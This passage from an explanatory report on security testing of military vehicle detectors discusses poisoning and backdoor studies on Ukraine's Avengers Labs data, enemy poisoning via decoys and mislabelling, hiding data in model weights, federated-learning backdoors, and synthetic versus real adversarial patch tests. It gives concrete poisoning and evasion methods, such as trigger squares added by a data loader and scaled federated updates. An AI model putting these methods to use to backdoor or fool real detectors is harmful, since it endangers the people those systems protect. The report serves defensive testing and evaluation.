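For comparison, the American company Scale AI's *Ukraine Dataset Terms of Use* let anyone who accepts them download its Ukraine datasets, alter the data and share the altered versions for non-commercial purposes. A tester could do every step of a poisoning study under those terms, although Scale can end a user's access at any time. Unlike a government at war, Scale doesn't have to worry that its datasets will help an enemy.

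### Could a tester run a poisoning study on Avengers Labs?

The published terms don't make clear whether such a study would be allowed. The table covers each step, based on the Ukrainian and British announcements and the press reports. The contracts may be more specific.

| Step | What is known about Avengers Labs | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Alter training images and labels | Companies select data by target type and train on them. No published rule on altering copies. | Open |
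| Retrain many times | Training is the purpose of the platform. No published limit on runs or computing time. | Allowed, amount open |
| Add triggers to test images | Companies can test models. No published rule on altering the test images. | Open |
| Inspect samples | Companies can't download the footage and, by most accounts, can't view it. | Apparently forbidden |
| Take results out | Trained models can leave. No published rule on statistics or example images. | Partly allowed |
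| Let others repeat the study | Only approved organisations get in, and the data keep changing. | Difficult |

Altering the data may be fairly easy, because a tester can do it as the images are loaded. During training, a program called a data loader reads each image from storage, prepares it and passes it to the model. A tester could write a loader that pastes a checked square onto 300 selected tanks and deletes those tanks from the labels, leaving the stored frames unchanged. Developers routinely use loaders to crop images or change their brightness so that a model sees more variety. A tester would therefore need permission to run their own loader, but not to edit the archive. A loader can also add the square to the test images.

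The main difficulty with retraining is the cost of computer time. The experiment suggested earlier for COCO, with three dataset sizes and three numbers of poisoned images, requires nine poisoned detectors, nine controls with the same wrong labels but no square, and three detectors trained on unaltered data. With five runs of each, a tester has to train 105 detectors. A company might train as many while tuning a product, but a ministry that pays for the computers in wartime may prefer to use that time on the product.

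The ban on viewing the footage is a bigger obstacle to testing. Slovo i Dilo reports that companies can't watch the videos, although Fakti.bg's *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos* describes the restriction as no direct access to the "entire archive", which might allow them to view samples. A tester who can't look at any frames can use the labelled boxes to place the square in the middle of each tank's box, but can't check whether it covers the turret or falls beside the hull. Running the clean detector on the same patched images would at least show how many misses occur because the square blocks the tank from view.

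Blind testing is a bigger problem for methods that detect poisoned data. If such a method flags 200 frames that the tester didn't alter, they may be false alarms, unusual but genuine images, or frames that somebody else has poisoned. The tester couldn't tell which without looking at them. Many defences also need clean images, which a member of the ministry's staff would have to verify.

Medical researchers have partly solved the problem of working with data they can't see. On OpenSAFELY, a British platform for research on patients' records, researchers write their programs using invented records, then have them run on the real ones. Staff check the results before releasing them, and the programs are public. Ukraine could do something similar by clearing a few hundred harmless frames for release, perhaps of wrecks whose images are already widely available online. Testers could use these frames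 to check that their squares look right, then run the same program on the full dataset.

Letting the tester leave with an attack success rate should be less sensitive than letting them leave with a model, because the rate is calculated from two counts that don't reveal what any frame looks like. Companies already release some statistics. The head of one, for example, told The New York Times that his model had an error rate below 5% during training. A success rate might still reveal a weakness, so the ministry would probably want to check it first. The tester can leave the poisoned detectors behind, and the ministry should insist on this so that a backdoored military detector doesn't end up on a drone by mistake.

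Other researchers can't repeat a study if the data have changed, so the ministry would need to keep a frozen version of the subset and the list of frames that the tester altered. A second British company could then repeat the study if it were among the 12. It is less clear whether a university could, because the British government promises access to "innovators and researchers" but the published competition is for companies.

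Whatever its terms, a data-sharing agreement cannot supply combat footage of Russian tanks with a tester's printed patch on them, because testers cannot attach patches to enemy tanks. For physical tests, the platform can only provide the detector, and someone else has to film the patches.

No public announcement or press report on Avengers Labs mentions a poisoning or evasion test, and there is no public example yet of any other security evaluation on the platform. Companies or ministries may have run some without publishing them, which would be understandable in wartime. The platform's value for security testing is therefore unproven and depends on what its owners might allow.

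### Can an opponent poison the shared data?

Russia can corrupt the dataset without hacking DELTA, because the images show its own vehicles. It can paint its tanks, cover them or put out decoys. If annotators label a wooden decoy as a tank, detectors trained on the image learn to identify decoys as tanks. If most Russian tanks in a subset carry the same white letter, a detector may come to rely on the letter, which crews can later paint over.

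A backdoor that hides tanks is harder to plant in this way, because the annotators would also have to leave the marked tanks unlabelled. A corrupt annotator could do this, but it might also happen without one if the ministry uses an existing detector to propose the labels, a common way to save work. A tank with a patch that fools the detector would get no label unless a person noticed the omission. The next detector would then train on an image in which a patched tank counts as background, turning a successful evasion attack into a small poisoning attack. The ministry hasn't explained how it labels its frames, so the size of this risk is unknown.

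The dataset's size offers little protection. Suppose an attacker gets 300 poisoned frames into the 5 million, a share of 0.006%. If inspectors check 10,000 frames at random, the chance that they see at least one of the 300 is:

1 − (1 − 0.00006)^10,000 ≈ 45%

They would also have to recognise it as suspicious. According to UNIAN's summary, companies choose thousands or tens of thousands of images of one type of target, such as tanks in winter, rather than training on the whole archive. If a company selects 20,000 frames of tanks in winter and all 300 poisoned frames are among them, 1.5% of its training data is poisoned, which is 250 times the rate in the full archive.

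The platform's data have an advantage over images from the web because the ministry knows which unit and flight most frames came from and can remove a poisoned frame for all users at once. But because the data are centralized, one poisoned subset can affect dozens of companies, and those that can't view the frames depend on the ministry to find the problem. This is a good reason to let at least one independent team inspect the data and run detection methods on them.

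### Can a trained model leak the data?

Even when downloads are banned, some information about the data can leave in the models trained on it. The usual concern is membership inference, in which an attacker finds out whether a particular image was in the training set. Models tend to give higher confidence scores on images they were trained on, so an unusually high score suggests that the image was in the set. For a tank detector this would rarely reveal much, since Russia already knows that Ukraine films Russian tanks.

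A dishonest company could take out more by hiding images in the model's weights. Suppose a detector has 25 million weights of 32 bits each. Replacing the last four bits of every weight with image data would hardly affect accuracy, and it would store 100 million bits, or 12.5 megabytes. That is enough for about 125 compressed frames of 100 kilobytes each. The platform could erase the hidden images by rounding the weights before export, but there are other ways to hide data in a model.

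Still, 125 frames out of 5 million are a small loss, and Ukraine has already anonymised them and delayed their release. Vetting also makes it less likely that a company would try to take them. The restriction on downloads stops anyone from taking the whole archive, which is its main purpose.

A captured drone is probably a bigger danger. Drones crash or fail to explode, and an opponent who recovers one may be able to read the model from its computer. The opponent can then compute a patch against the real detector instead of a surrogate. If 30 companies train on the same frames, their detectors may also share weaknesses, so a patch that works against one product could work against others. If the companies agreed, testers on Avengers Labs could measure this by computing patches against one company's detector and counting how often those patches fool the rest.

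### Would the data be useful for another war?

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, warned in the New York Times report that Ukrainian data may be less useful in conflicts with other weapons and equipment. The evidence from radar images supports her warning, because classifiers that did very well on familiar ground did badly in new places. A detector trained on Russian tanks in Ukrainian fields might struggle with Chinese vehicles on a tropical island.

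The objection is weaker for Britain, Germany and Denmark, because they mostly prepare to fight Russia and the terrain in the Baltic states is fairly similar to parts of Ukraine. The age of the data may be a bigger problem than where it was collected. Russian crews have added cages, nets and metal sheds to their tanks during the war, so a detector trained on footage from 2022 may not recognise the tanks of 2026. The ministry's regular updates help with this.

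The archive also has a bias that updates can't remove, because it contains only targets that Ukrainian drones filmed and somebody then noticed. Well-hidden vehicles are missing or count as background, and these are the cases that matter for evasion. A tester can use the archive to measure how much a pasted patch lowers the detection rate of visible tanks, but not to estimate how many tanks an opponent could hide in practice.

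Poisoning studies have less need for data that perfectly matches the next war. Whether 300 poisoned images are enough to plant a backdoor probably depends more on the model and its training than on whether the tanks in the images are Russian or Chinese. The result would be useful even to an army that never expects to fight in Eastern Europe.

### What about the people in the footage?

The people in the footage didn't agree to its use. Much of it shows small drones catching and killing Russian soldiers, and companies now use it to develop weapons that may kill others. The anonymisation that Ukraine describes is meant to protect military personnel, and it isn't clear whether it protects the people filmed. According to Slovo i Dilo, the licences have no separate clause on human rights. Ukraine says that governments whose companies get access are responsible for complying with the Geneva Conventions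 and other treaties. Scale AI's public terms are stricter in one respect, since they forbid using the data to identify people.

Armies have never asked for consent before filming an enemy, and requiring it would end military reconnaissance. So Ukraine shouldn't need consent to record and use such footage in its own defence. Passing the footage to foreign companies that will sell the resulting products elsewhere is harder to justify, because the soldiers in it can't object and some of the people filmed may be civilians.

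Security testers can reduce the problem fairly easily by choosing tanks and trucks and leaving out infantry, since the platform sorts its data by target. Frames of vehicles can still show people, and the vehicles may have crews inside, but a study of patches on tanks doesn't need footage of individual soldiers being hunted. Testing whether an attack makes a detector mistake civilians for soldiers would require images of people, and there would be a stronger reason for using them.

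### Is federated learning an alternative?

Federated learning lets several owners train one model together without putting their data in one place. A coordinator sends the current model to each owner, who trains it on local data and returns only the changes to the weights. The coordinator averages these changes and sends out the improved model, and the cycle repeats. If n₁, n₂ and so on are the numbers of images that each owner holds and N is their total, the new model is:

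new weights = old weights + (n₁ ÷ N) × change₁ + (n₂ ÷ N) × change₂ + …

NATO members could train a shared tank detector in this way without showing each other any footage. But the method also exposes the detector to poisoning, because nobody else can check what each country trains on. Suppose ten countries hold the same number of images and an attacker controls the computers of one. The attacker trains a backdoor into the local model, and averaging reduces its effect to a tenth. If the attacker multiplies the changes to the model by ten before returning them, the shared model gets the backdoor at nearly full strength. The coordinator can limit the size of the changes, but an attacker can still send smaller ones round after round. The changes can also reveal information about the training images. Encryption can hide each country's changes from the coordinator, but then the coordinator can't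 check each one for signs of an attack.

Some tests would be easier in a federated system. A country that agreed to take part could poison a copy of its own data, inspect every image and measure the effect on a trial version of the shared model, without asking the other nine for their footage. The country would still need the others' permission to run the trial, and an outside researcher would need at least one country willing to share.

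## Can synthetic data stand in for real military data?

A tester who can't get real footage can make synthetic images instead. These can improve a detector trained on few real images, and simulated scenes are good for finding out why an attack or a defence fails. There is much less evidence that the attack success rate (ASR) on synthetic images predicts the rate on measured images, which come from a real sensor.

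### How do researchers make synthetic military images?

The older method starts with a 3D model of the vehicle. Fokkinga and colleagues took 2,250 images of their 15 vehicle types from a TNO rendering system, which works roughly like this:

1. Load a vehicle model into Blender, a free rendering program, and choose its paint and configuration.
2. Place it in a panoramic photograph of a landscape, which supplies the background and the light.
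3. Set the distance to the camera and the angles at which the vehicle is turned and tilted.
4. Render the image and derive the labelled box from the known position of the model.

A radar simulator also needs a 3D model of the vehicle, but it calculates how radio waves bounce off the vehicle's plates and corners. It adds up the echoes along the radar's flight path and processes them into an image, as a real radar would. The user must supply the viewing angle, frequency and resolution.

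Both kinds of simulation let the tester control the geometry exactly, and the labels are correct by construction. The simulated data differs from measured data wherever the model is too simple. A real tank has dents, mud and boxes strapped to the turret, and the ground around it reflects radio waves in ways that take a lot of computing power to simulate.

The newer method uses a diffusion model, a generator that learns to turn random noise into an image by removing the noise step by step. A general-purpose generator can draw a convincing armoured vehicle but often doesn't know a Boxer from a Fuchs, two German-built troop carriers. Fokkinga and colleagues therefore adapted a generator called FLUX to each vehicle type:

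1. An AI model wrote a caption for each real photograph, describing the vehicle and its surroundings.
2. The researchers trained a small set of extra weights for each type on 8 or 24 captioned photographs, leaving FLUX's own weights unchanged. This technique is called low-rank adaptation (LoRA).
3. GPT-4 wrote new captions with other backgrounds, weather and light.
4. FLUX generated 150 images of each type from these captions.
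5. A general-purpose detector drew a box around the vehicle. The label came from the adapted model that had produced the image.

Diffusion needs no 3D model, and a line of text can add dust or evening light, but text gives much weaker control over geometry. An image generated from a caption describing a Boxer half hidden behind boulders and seen from the front corner didn't match the caption, and FLUX tended to show vehicles from the front or slightly from the side. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (Meier, 2025), a report for the Swiss defence technology agency armasuisse, mentions vehicles with the wrong number of axles and launchers out of proportion to their trucks. Such errors matter for target recognition. The Fuchs has three axles and the Russian BTR-80 has four, so a generated Fuchs with an extra axle would train a detector to confuse the two.

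The two methods can be combined. Fokkinga and colleagues extracted the outlines of vehicles from the Blender images and used an add-on called ControlNet to make FLUX follow them. This fixed the viewpoint but brought back the need for a 3D model. Because the outlines covered only the vehicle, it could look sharper than its background.

### Do synthetic images make a detector more accurate?

Synthetic images help when a detector also trains on real images, but they are a poor replacement for them. Fokkinga and colleagues trained the same detector on different mixtures of these images and tested each version on 449 real photographs. The table shows the mean average precision (mAP) at an overlap threshold of 0.5, averaged over three training runs. "Guided diffusion" means FLUX with the outlines.

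| Training data | 8 real images per type (%) | 24 real images per type (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 62.9 | 83.1 |
| Rendered only (no real images) | 26.6 | 26.6 |
| Diffusion only | 48.8 | 57.7 |
| Guided diffusion only | 52.9 | 55.8 |
| Real + rendered | 77.8 | 87.9 |
| Real + diffusion | 70.9 | 85.9 |
| Real + guided diffusion | 76.0 | 88.2 |
| Real + rendered + diffusion | 79.1 | 88.4 |
| Real + rendered + guided diffusion | 82.7 | 89.3 |

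A detector trained on 120 real photographs (8 for each of 15 types) did far better than one trained on 2,250 rendered images. But adding the rendered images to the photographs raised the score by 15 points. Adding diffusion images raised it less, even though they worked better than rendered images when used alone. Fokkinga and colleagues think the rendered images contribute viewpoints that the photographs lack. With 24 photographs per type, the gain from rendered images shrank to about 5 points, so synthetic images help most when real photographs are very scarce.

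The "diffusion only" scores slightly overstate the method's performance, because the generator had learned from the same 8 or 24 photographs. The researchers also used another 150 real photographs to choose the best version of every detector, including the one trained only on rendered images, so a tester with no real images would probably do worse. Most of the test photographs show vehicles close up, so the results may not apply to tanks a few pixels wide, where poor blending with the background could matter more.

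Meier cites two civilian studies that also found real images better for training. In one, Geng and colleagues compared images generated by Stable Diffusion with photographs retrieved from its training data. Classifiers trained on the photographs consistently did better. So it makes sense to search for suitable photographs before generating images. That is often impossible in defence. South Korean researchers then rely on synthetic data, which Lee and colleagues worry may not represent real scenarios.

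The extra images also let a security tester use lower poisoning rates. With 360 photographs and 2,250 rendered images, 1% is 26 images, instead of three or four with the photographs alone. But if the tester adds the trigger only to rendered images, the detector may learn to respond to it only in images that look rendered. The backdoor would then seem weak on real photographs for a reason unrelated to the attack. Poisoning the same share of both kinds of image would reduce this problem.

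### Do attacks made with synthetic data work on measured data?

The most direct study, *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2024), found that attacks made with synthetic data work about half as often as attacks made with measured data. It used SAMPLE, the American radar dataset that pairs simulated and measured images of ten vehicles. Five of the vehicles are American, including an M1 tank.

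The researchers imagined an opponent who has never seen the radar's images but knows its own vehicles well enough to simulate them. This is a realistic assumption, since an army has plans of its own tanks and can work out much about the radar from the signals it receives. The experiment had four steps:

1. Train eleven target networks on the measured images.
2. Train two surrogate models of the same design, ResNet-18, one on the synthetic images and one on the measured images.
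3. Use each surrogate to compute small changes to the pixels that should cause an error. With the synthetic surrogate, this step used only synthetic images.
4. Add these changes to the measured images and count how often the target networks name the wrong vehicle.

The attacks could change each pixel by at most 16/255, or about 6% of the brightness range. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) for six established attacks.

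| Attack | How it makes the changes | ASR with measured surrogate (%) | ASR with synthetic surrogate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Step by step for each image | 51.9 | 25.0 |
| TI | Step by step, allowing for small shifts | 78.7 | 42.5 |
| CDA | With a trained generator | 79.5 | 39.5 |
| BIA | With a trained generator | 79.0 | 41.1 |
| DF-UA | One pattern for all images | 47.5 | 28.2 |
| CS-UA | One pattern for all images | 48.0 | 25.7 |

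Each attack was 41% to 52% less successful when the attacker had only synthetic data. The attacks still caused more errors than random noise, which caused errors in less than 0.2% of the images. An army that kept its radar images secret would therefore have some protection, but not enough to ignore these attacks.

The exact rates are less informative. Because SAMPLE is small, Peng and colleagues trained their target networks on all the measured images and then attacked the same images. The networks' accuracy of nearly 100% therefore does not show how well they would classify new images, and the ASR could differ on those too. The vehicles also appear from a narrow range of directions, at elevation angles between 14° and 17°. Changing pixels requires access to the radar's data, which an opponent in the field would not have.

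Peng and colleagues improved the synthetic surrogate by adjusting its architecture and changing its training. They trained it so that the pixel changes computed from it would be similar for a synthetic image and a noisy copy of that image, which made it less sensitive to details peculiar to the simulation. The ASR for PGD rose from 25.0% to 47.4%, close to the measured surrogate's 51.9%, although the measured surrogate had not been improved in the same way. For the stronger TI attack, the ASR rose from 42.5% to 56.2%, well short of the measured surrogate's 78.7%.

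Their most useful result for testers is that a simulator good enough for training a classifier may be a poor tool for developing attacks, and the other way round. The usual way to judge synthetic data is to train a classifier on the synthetic images and measure its accuracy on real ones. The original surrogate recognised more than 99.9% of the synthetic images but only 66.5% of the real ones. Adding noise during training raised its accuracy on real images to 90.9%, but the ASR of attacks made with it fell from 25.0% to 17.6%. The version that produced the strongest attacks, with an ASR of 45.2%, was only 46.8% accurate on real images.

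The study does not show whether a wholly synthetic test would predict the result of a measured one, because all its target networks were trained on measured images. A tester could check this with SAMPLE by training and attacking the targets with synthetic images, then comparing the ASRs with those from a test that uses only the measured halves of the same pairs. Holding back some pairs from training would also avoid the reuse of the test images.

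Later work on radar hasn't filled this gap. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, simulated an attack that an opponent could carry out without access to the radar's data, by placing metal corner reflectors on and around a vehicle. Earlier simulations assumed that the opponent knows the radar's viewing direction. Lemeire and colleagues dropped this assumption and calculated how each reflector's echo changes with the angle. Four reflectors fooled one network in 69.1% of cases, although the attacker needed full knowledge of the network. They report that nobody has published an end-to-end test of such an attack with a real radar in flight, so the only evidence comes from simulation. Corner reflectors are cheap and easy to place, so a small trial with a parked truck and a radar aircraft seems well worth the cost.

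### What do simulated scenes do better than recordings?

A simulator lets testers change one thing at a time. *Synthetic Dataset Generation for Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2022) describes a demonstration in which this helped expose a weak defence. The researchers, from Intel and the research organisation MITRE, built a tool for CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, as part of a DARPA programme on protecting AI from deception.

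In their scene, a pedestrian walks past a wall with an adversarial patch on it. The defence assumes that the background doesn't move, so it blanks out everything that stays still, including the patch. This worked while the camera was fixed. When the researchers reran the scene with slight camera movement, the whole background shifted from frame to frame and the defence left the patch in place. This kind of defence would be useless on a drone, which is never completely still, but a tester who had only fixed-camera recordings might never find out.

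Liu, Singh and colleagues showed a similar failure with a defence that looks for unusual colours and fine patterns. The defence had learned from low-resolution images and found the patch in those, but in a high-resolution image, parts of the defence pointed to the wrong place or flagged many harmless areas. They present these as illustrated examples and give no success rates, so the results show how the defences can fail but not how often.

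Simulation would have four advantages in the tank example:

- Testers can repeat a trial exactly. They can render the same tank on the same road with the patch, with a random pattern and with nothing on it, so any difference comes from the patch. During a real trial the sun moves and clouds pass.
- They can vary the conditions systematically. Ten flying heights, twelve directions and five kinds of weather make 600 combinations, or 1,800 images with the two controls. Filming all of them would take months of waiting for the right weather.
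- The patch behaves like part of the scene. In CARLA, a patch in the shade is dark and a patch seen from the side looks narrow.
- Testers can often share the scene without releasing secret footage. A short configuration file and a starting number for the random generator let others recreate the images on their own computers.

Synthetic data reduces the secrecy problem but does not remove it. An accurate radar model of an army's own tank can be as sensitive as measured images of it. A diffusion model can also leak its training photographs. One trained for 2,000 steps on eight photographs, with one photograph per step, processes each photograph 250 times and may learn to reproduce parts of it. An owner of secret images should check for near-copies before releasing the diffusion model or its output.

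Because synthetic data is easy to vary, it also helps attackers make better patches. Liu, Singh and colleagues computed patches from one, five and ten videos of a pedestrian, and the patch from ten videos worked best. This is mostly good for testers, because a weak patch makes a detector look safer than it is.

The choice of scene can still tilt a simulated trial toward the attacker or the defender. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a test in the CARLA driving simulator in which the researchers put their patches on trucks because the patches suited flat surfaces. That is reasonable for a demonstration, but the same patches might do worse on a tank, which has few large flat panels.

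### Can testers simulate a real place?

CARLA's streets are invented, so a tester can't be sure that a patch that works there will also work on a particular training ground. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) instead rebuild a real scene from photographs taken from many sides. Software turns the photographs into a cloud of small coloured blobs that a computer can display from new positions. They then attach the patch to an object in this reconstruction and move a virtual camera around it to map the distances and angles at which the patch works, rather than reporting a single attack success rate.

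They compared the method with photographs of printed patches in seven real scenes. The attack success rate in the reconstruction agreed with the physical one to 99.3%, compared with 93.5% when they pasted and warped the patch in an image. Both figures are averages over many views, which can hide large errors in a few. When the camera was close and looked at the patch from a steep sideways angle, pasting, unlike the reconstruction, predicted a high success rate even though the physical patch almost never worked.

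This is the best evidence so far that a synthetic test of a patch can match a physical one. But Yuan and Zhang calibrated the reconstruction with real photographs of the same scenes, so the two tests might agree less closely at a site without such photographs. The method handles flat patches in mostly static scenes, and they tested it on everyday objects and street scenes, not on military vehicles seen from the air.

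Synthetic images made from photographs of a real vehicle should suit an army that owns the vehicle it wants to protect or detect. A drone could photograph a parked truck on a training ground in an afternoon, and testers could then try hundreds of adversarial patches on the synthetic images without printing them. This would help less with an opponent's vehicle, which the army can't photograph as freely.

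### What can a simulation not settle?

A defence may learn to recognise the simulation instead of the attack. Suppose a tester mixes 500 clean photographs with 500 rendered images that contain a trigger, and a detection method separates them perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. The method may only be detecting the unusually clean edges of rendered images. To avoid this, the images with and without the trigger must come from the same source. Even then, a defence tuned on rendered images may fail on photographs, where a trigger patch has softer edges and the rest of the image is more cluttered.

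Missing sensor noise can cause the opposite error. *Training robust anomaly detection using ML-Enhanced simulations* (Feldman, 2020), a study of satellite telemetry, warns that simulated signals are often too clean, so a system that learns from them what is normal may raise an alarm at ordinary noise. Feldman proposed learning the noise from real recordings and adding it to the simulation. But the pandemic cut off access to the realistic simulators planned for the work, and Feldman had to demonstrate the idea on simplified artificial signals, which left it largely untested.

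Noise may matter less to attacks than to defences. When Peng and colleagues blurred their synthetic images or added speckle, the grainy noise typical of radar, the attacks worked about as well as before. They suspect that the vehicle's reflecting structure matters more than image quality. But noise can trigger false alarms in a defence that looks for anything unusual. To check the false-alarm rate, testers need only run the defence on a few hundred clean measured images, without printing any patches.

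The generator could also be compromised. Meier describes a criminal group that stole users' login details by publishing a malicious extension for ComfyUI, a popular interface for Stable Diffusion. Downloaded model files can hide malicious code too. These attacks target the user's computer rather than the images, and ordinary security measures such as scanning files and isolating the computer offer some protection.

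Poisoned training data would be harder to spot. FLUX learned from a large collection of images before Fokkinga and colleagues adapted it, and they used other pretrained models to write the captions and draw the boxes. If an attacker had added pictures of trucks with a checked square and the caption "tank" to such a collection, the generator might sometimes produce a truck when asked for a tank, and the image would be mislabeled. No public evidence shows that this has happened to a generator of military images, and the later training on real photographs might weaken the effect.

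Such a backdoor could also make the clean twin useless as a control. If both detectors learned from images made by the same compromised generator, both would fail, and the testers might wrongly blame obstruction. A second twin trained only on Blender images would help, since a rendering program doesn't learn from data.

Labels can be wrong even without an attacker. The automatic labeller in Fokkinga and colleagues' study kept only one box per image, yet one of their captions mentions a passing support truck. If that truck appeared in the image, it would have had no label, like the tanks in an object disappearance attack. The researchers checked the generated labels and found them well aligned with the vehicles, so the problem was probably small in that study. Still, a tester measuring weak backdoors should count unlabelled vehicles first.

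### How can testers check a synthetic test against reality?

Testers can run the same attacks and defences in the simulator and on a small set of measured data, then check whether both tests rank them in the same order. A simulator that overstates every attack success rate (ASR) by 20 percentage points can still identify the most dangerous patch, but if it gets the order wrong, testers will print the wrong patches.

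For the tank detector, such a check could look like this:

1. Choose six to ten patches that should differ widely in strength, including a random pattern as a control, and two or three defences.
2. Run the synthetic test and write down the results before filming anything.
3. Film the printed patches on a real vehicle at the heights and angles that the simulation covered.
4. Score both tests in the same way and compare the rankings, once for the patches and once for the defences.
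5. Compare the results separately for each height, angle and type of weather.

It is easy to score digital and physical tests inconsistently. *TPatch* (2024), a study of patches that attack car cameras, reports an attack success rate of 88.4% for hiding objects in digital images and 100% on the road. But the road figure comes from the best run of 150 consecutive frames, so it doesn't show that the patch worked better outdoors. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) criticizes physical tests for often presenting isolated successes and measures that don't allow a fair comparison. Testers should count every frame in which the vehicle is visible, in both digital and physical tests.

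Researchers who test robots in simulators have the same problem and have developed measures for it. *SimFoundry* (2026) uses two. The Pearson correlation shows how closely the simulated and real scores follow a straight line. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) shows how costly the ranking errors are. Applied to attacks, it works as follows. For each attack, find all the others that the two tests put in the opposite order, and take the largest difference in measured ASR among those pairs. If there are none, the value is zero. Then average over all attacks:

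MMRV = (largest difference for attack 1 + largest difference for attack 2 + …) ÷ number of attacks

Suppose testers compare two simulators with a measured trial of four patches:

| Patch | Measured ASR (%) | Simulator A (%) | Simulator B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large patch on the roof | 60 | 80 | 80 |
| Patch on the side | 40 | 45 | 60 |
| Small patch on the roof | 35 | 55 | 20 |
| Random pattern | 10 | 20 | 45 |

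Each simulator swaps one pair of patches that are adjacent in the real ranking, so an ordinary rank correlation is 0.8 for both. Simulator A reverses two patches that are only 5 points apart in reality, which gives an MMRV of (5 + 5) ÷ 4 = 2.5 points. Simulator B ranks the random pattern above a patch that is 25 points better, and its MMRV is 12.5 points. Simulator A is therefore the better guide to which patches to print.

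The same calculation on Peng and colleagues' figures, with the measured surrogate as the reference, gives an MMRV of only 2.5 points across the six attacks. The synthetic surrogate had the same top three attacks as the measured one and misordered only attacks with similar results. The rank correlation of 0.54 looks worse, and with only six attacks, chance alone would produce a value at least that high about one time in seven.

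The ranking of target networks is much less reliable. For the PGD attack on the ten networks other than ResNet-18, the MMRV is 24 points and the rank correlation is −0.14. ConvNeXt had the second-lowest ASR (42.0%) with the measured surrogate but the highest with the synthetic one. An army that used the synthetic surrogate to choose a robust network would therefore have rejected ConvNeXt.

No single surrogate gives a reliable ranking of networks. A Swin Transformer had the lowest attack success rate, 28.6%, when the surrogate was a ResNet-18 trained on measured data. When Peng and colleagues instead used a ConvNeXt trained on measured data, the attacks on the same Swin Transformer succeeded on every image. So even testers who have measured data should use several surrogates before they call one network more secure than another.

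A correct overall ranking can also hide errors that cancel out. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), another study of robots, therefore also compares results for each kind of disturbance. In a patch test, a simulator might overstate success at low heights and understate it at greater ones, so the average would look right. Comparing results at each height would reveal the error, if there are enough measured images at each height to keep the margin of error smaller than the differences of interest.

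Testers can improve the simulator by adjusting it until it agrees with the measured images, but that agreement is then no longer evidence that the simulator is accurate. They should hold back the images from some flights, preferably at another site, and use them only for the final check. This check covers only the conditions in the measured images, so images taken in summer can't validate simulated snow.

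If the simulator passes, testers can use it to search hundreds of patches and print the most promising few, but they should still report the ASR from the measured images. If the simulator ranks patches correctly but not defences, which could easily happen when rendered images are too clean, testers can still choose patches with it and test defences only on real images.

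## Can civilian datasets stand in for military ones?

Public photographs of streets, kitchens and parked cars are the cheapest substitute for military data, and most research on attacks against object detectors already uses them. Whether the results apply to military systems depends on what a tester wants to learn. Civilian data are good enough to show that an attack is possible. They also help testers develop a defence, as long as they have some military images for a final check. But they are poor for estimating how often an attack would succeed against a particular military system.

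### Showing that an attack is possible

A single success on a civilian dataset is enough to show that an attack can work. Chan and colleagues planted backdoors in YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN detectors trained on COCO, and a military developer can download the same standard designs. Little in the attack depends on what the objects are, so anyone who claims that a tank detector is immune has to explain why. A different sensor can be a good reason. For example, a printed pattern that relies on colour would probably do little against a thermal camera, so a demonstration on colour photographs is weaker evidence that the attack would work there. For radar, testers could use ATRNet-STAR, which contains radar images of civilian vehicles.

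A failed attack on civilian data is much weaker evidence. The researchers may have chosen an ineffective patch, or the attack may work better on military images.

The most useful civilian collection for printed patches comes from MITRE. *APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019) presents 1,011 photographs of 60 printed patches, each about 25 centimetres wide. The patches are meant to make a detector report one of ten everyday things, such as an apple, a cat or a suitcase, where there is none. The researchers computed the patches to fool three detectors trained on COCO, and 20 volunteers photographed them in public places with their phones.

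The table shows how often each detector reported the intended object in images with patches computed against that detector. "Small" patches cover less than 10% of the image.

| Detector | All patches, inserted digitally (%) | All patches, printed (%) | Small patches, inserted digitally (%) | Small patches, printed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50 | 17 | 7 | 15 |
| SSD | 23 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
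| RetinaNet | 39 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

The printed patches did much worse overall, partly because they were smaller. They generally covered about 2% of the image, while the digital ones covered 5% to 25%. Among small patches the gap is much narrower, and the printed ones did better against Faster R-CNN, although the 7% figure represents only 7 images out of 100. These results are enough to demonstrate that printed patches can sometimes fool a detector in uncontrolled surroundings.

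### How does AutoDetect find poisoned images?

*AutoDetect* is a direct test of whether a defence developed on civilian images also works on military ones. Liezenga and colleagues wanted a quick way to tell whether someone had added patches to a training set, without needing access to the detector. Their method relies on an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. A network trained on ordinary scenes should rebuild an unusual pattern badly. The method has five steps:

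1. Train the autoencoder on COCO's training images.
2. Have it rebuild a small set of images that somebody has verified as clean, and measure the error at every pixel. For MilCivVeh, this set had 99 images.
3. Average the errors over every square of 25 by 25 pixels, called a slice. The slices overlap, each one pixel further along than the last.
4. Fit a normal distribution to the slice errors of the clean images.
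5. For each new image, find the slice with the largest error. Flag the image if that error lies above a chosen percentile of the distribution, ideally the 95th or higher.

The image's suspicion score is therefore:

score = largest value, over all slices, of (sum of the pixel errors in the slice ÷ 625)

To test AutoDetect, Liezenga and colleagues blended a colourful patch 25 pixels wide into a random place in every test image and mixed the patched images with the originals. They compared it with PAD, a method that looks for regions that don't fit their surroundings, and with PaDiM, which factories use to spot defective products. The figures for TRACE, which examines a trained detector instead of the data alone, come from its own developers.

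| Method | AUROC on COCO | AUROC on VOC2007 | AUROC on MilCivVeh |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDetect | 0.965 | 0.970 | 0.941 |
| PAD | 0.633 | 0.725 | 0.902 |
| PaDiM | 0.637 | 0.555 | 0.538 |
| TRACE | 0.924 | 0.939 | — |

This result is more encouraging for civilian data than it first appears, because the 99 military images had no effect on the AUROC of 0.941. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and fitting a distribution doesn't change that order. The autoencoder was trained only on COCO. Training it on images from the dataset under test, such as MilCivVeh, didn't improve detection, though MilCivVeh may be too small for that.

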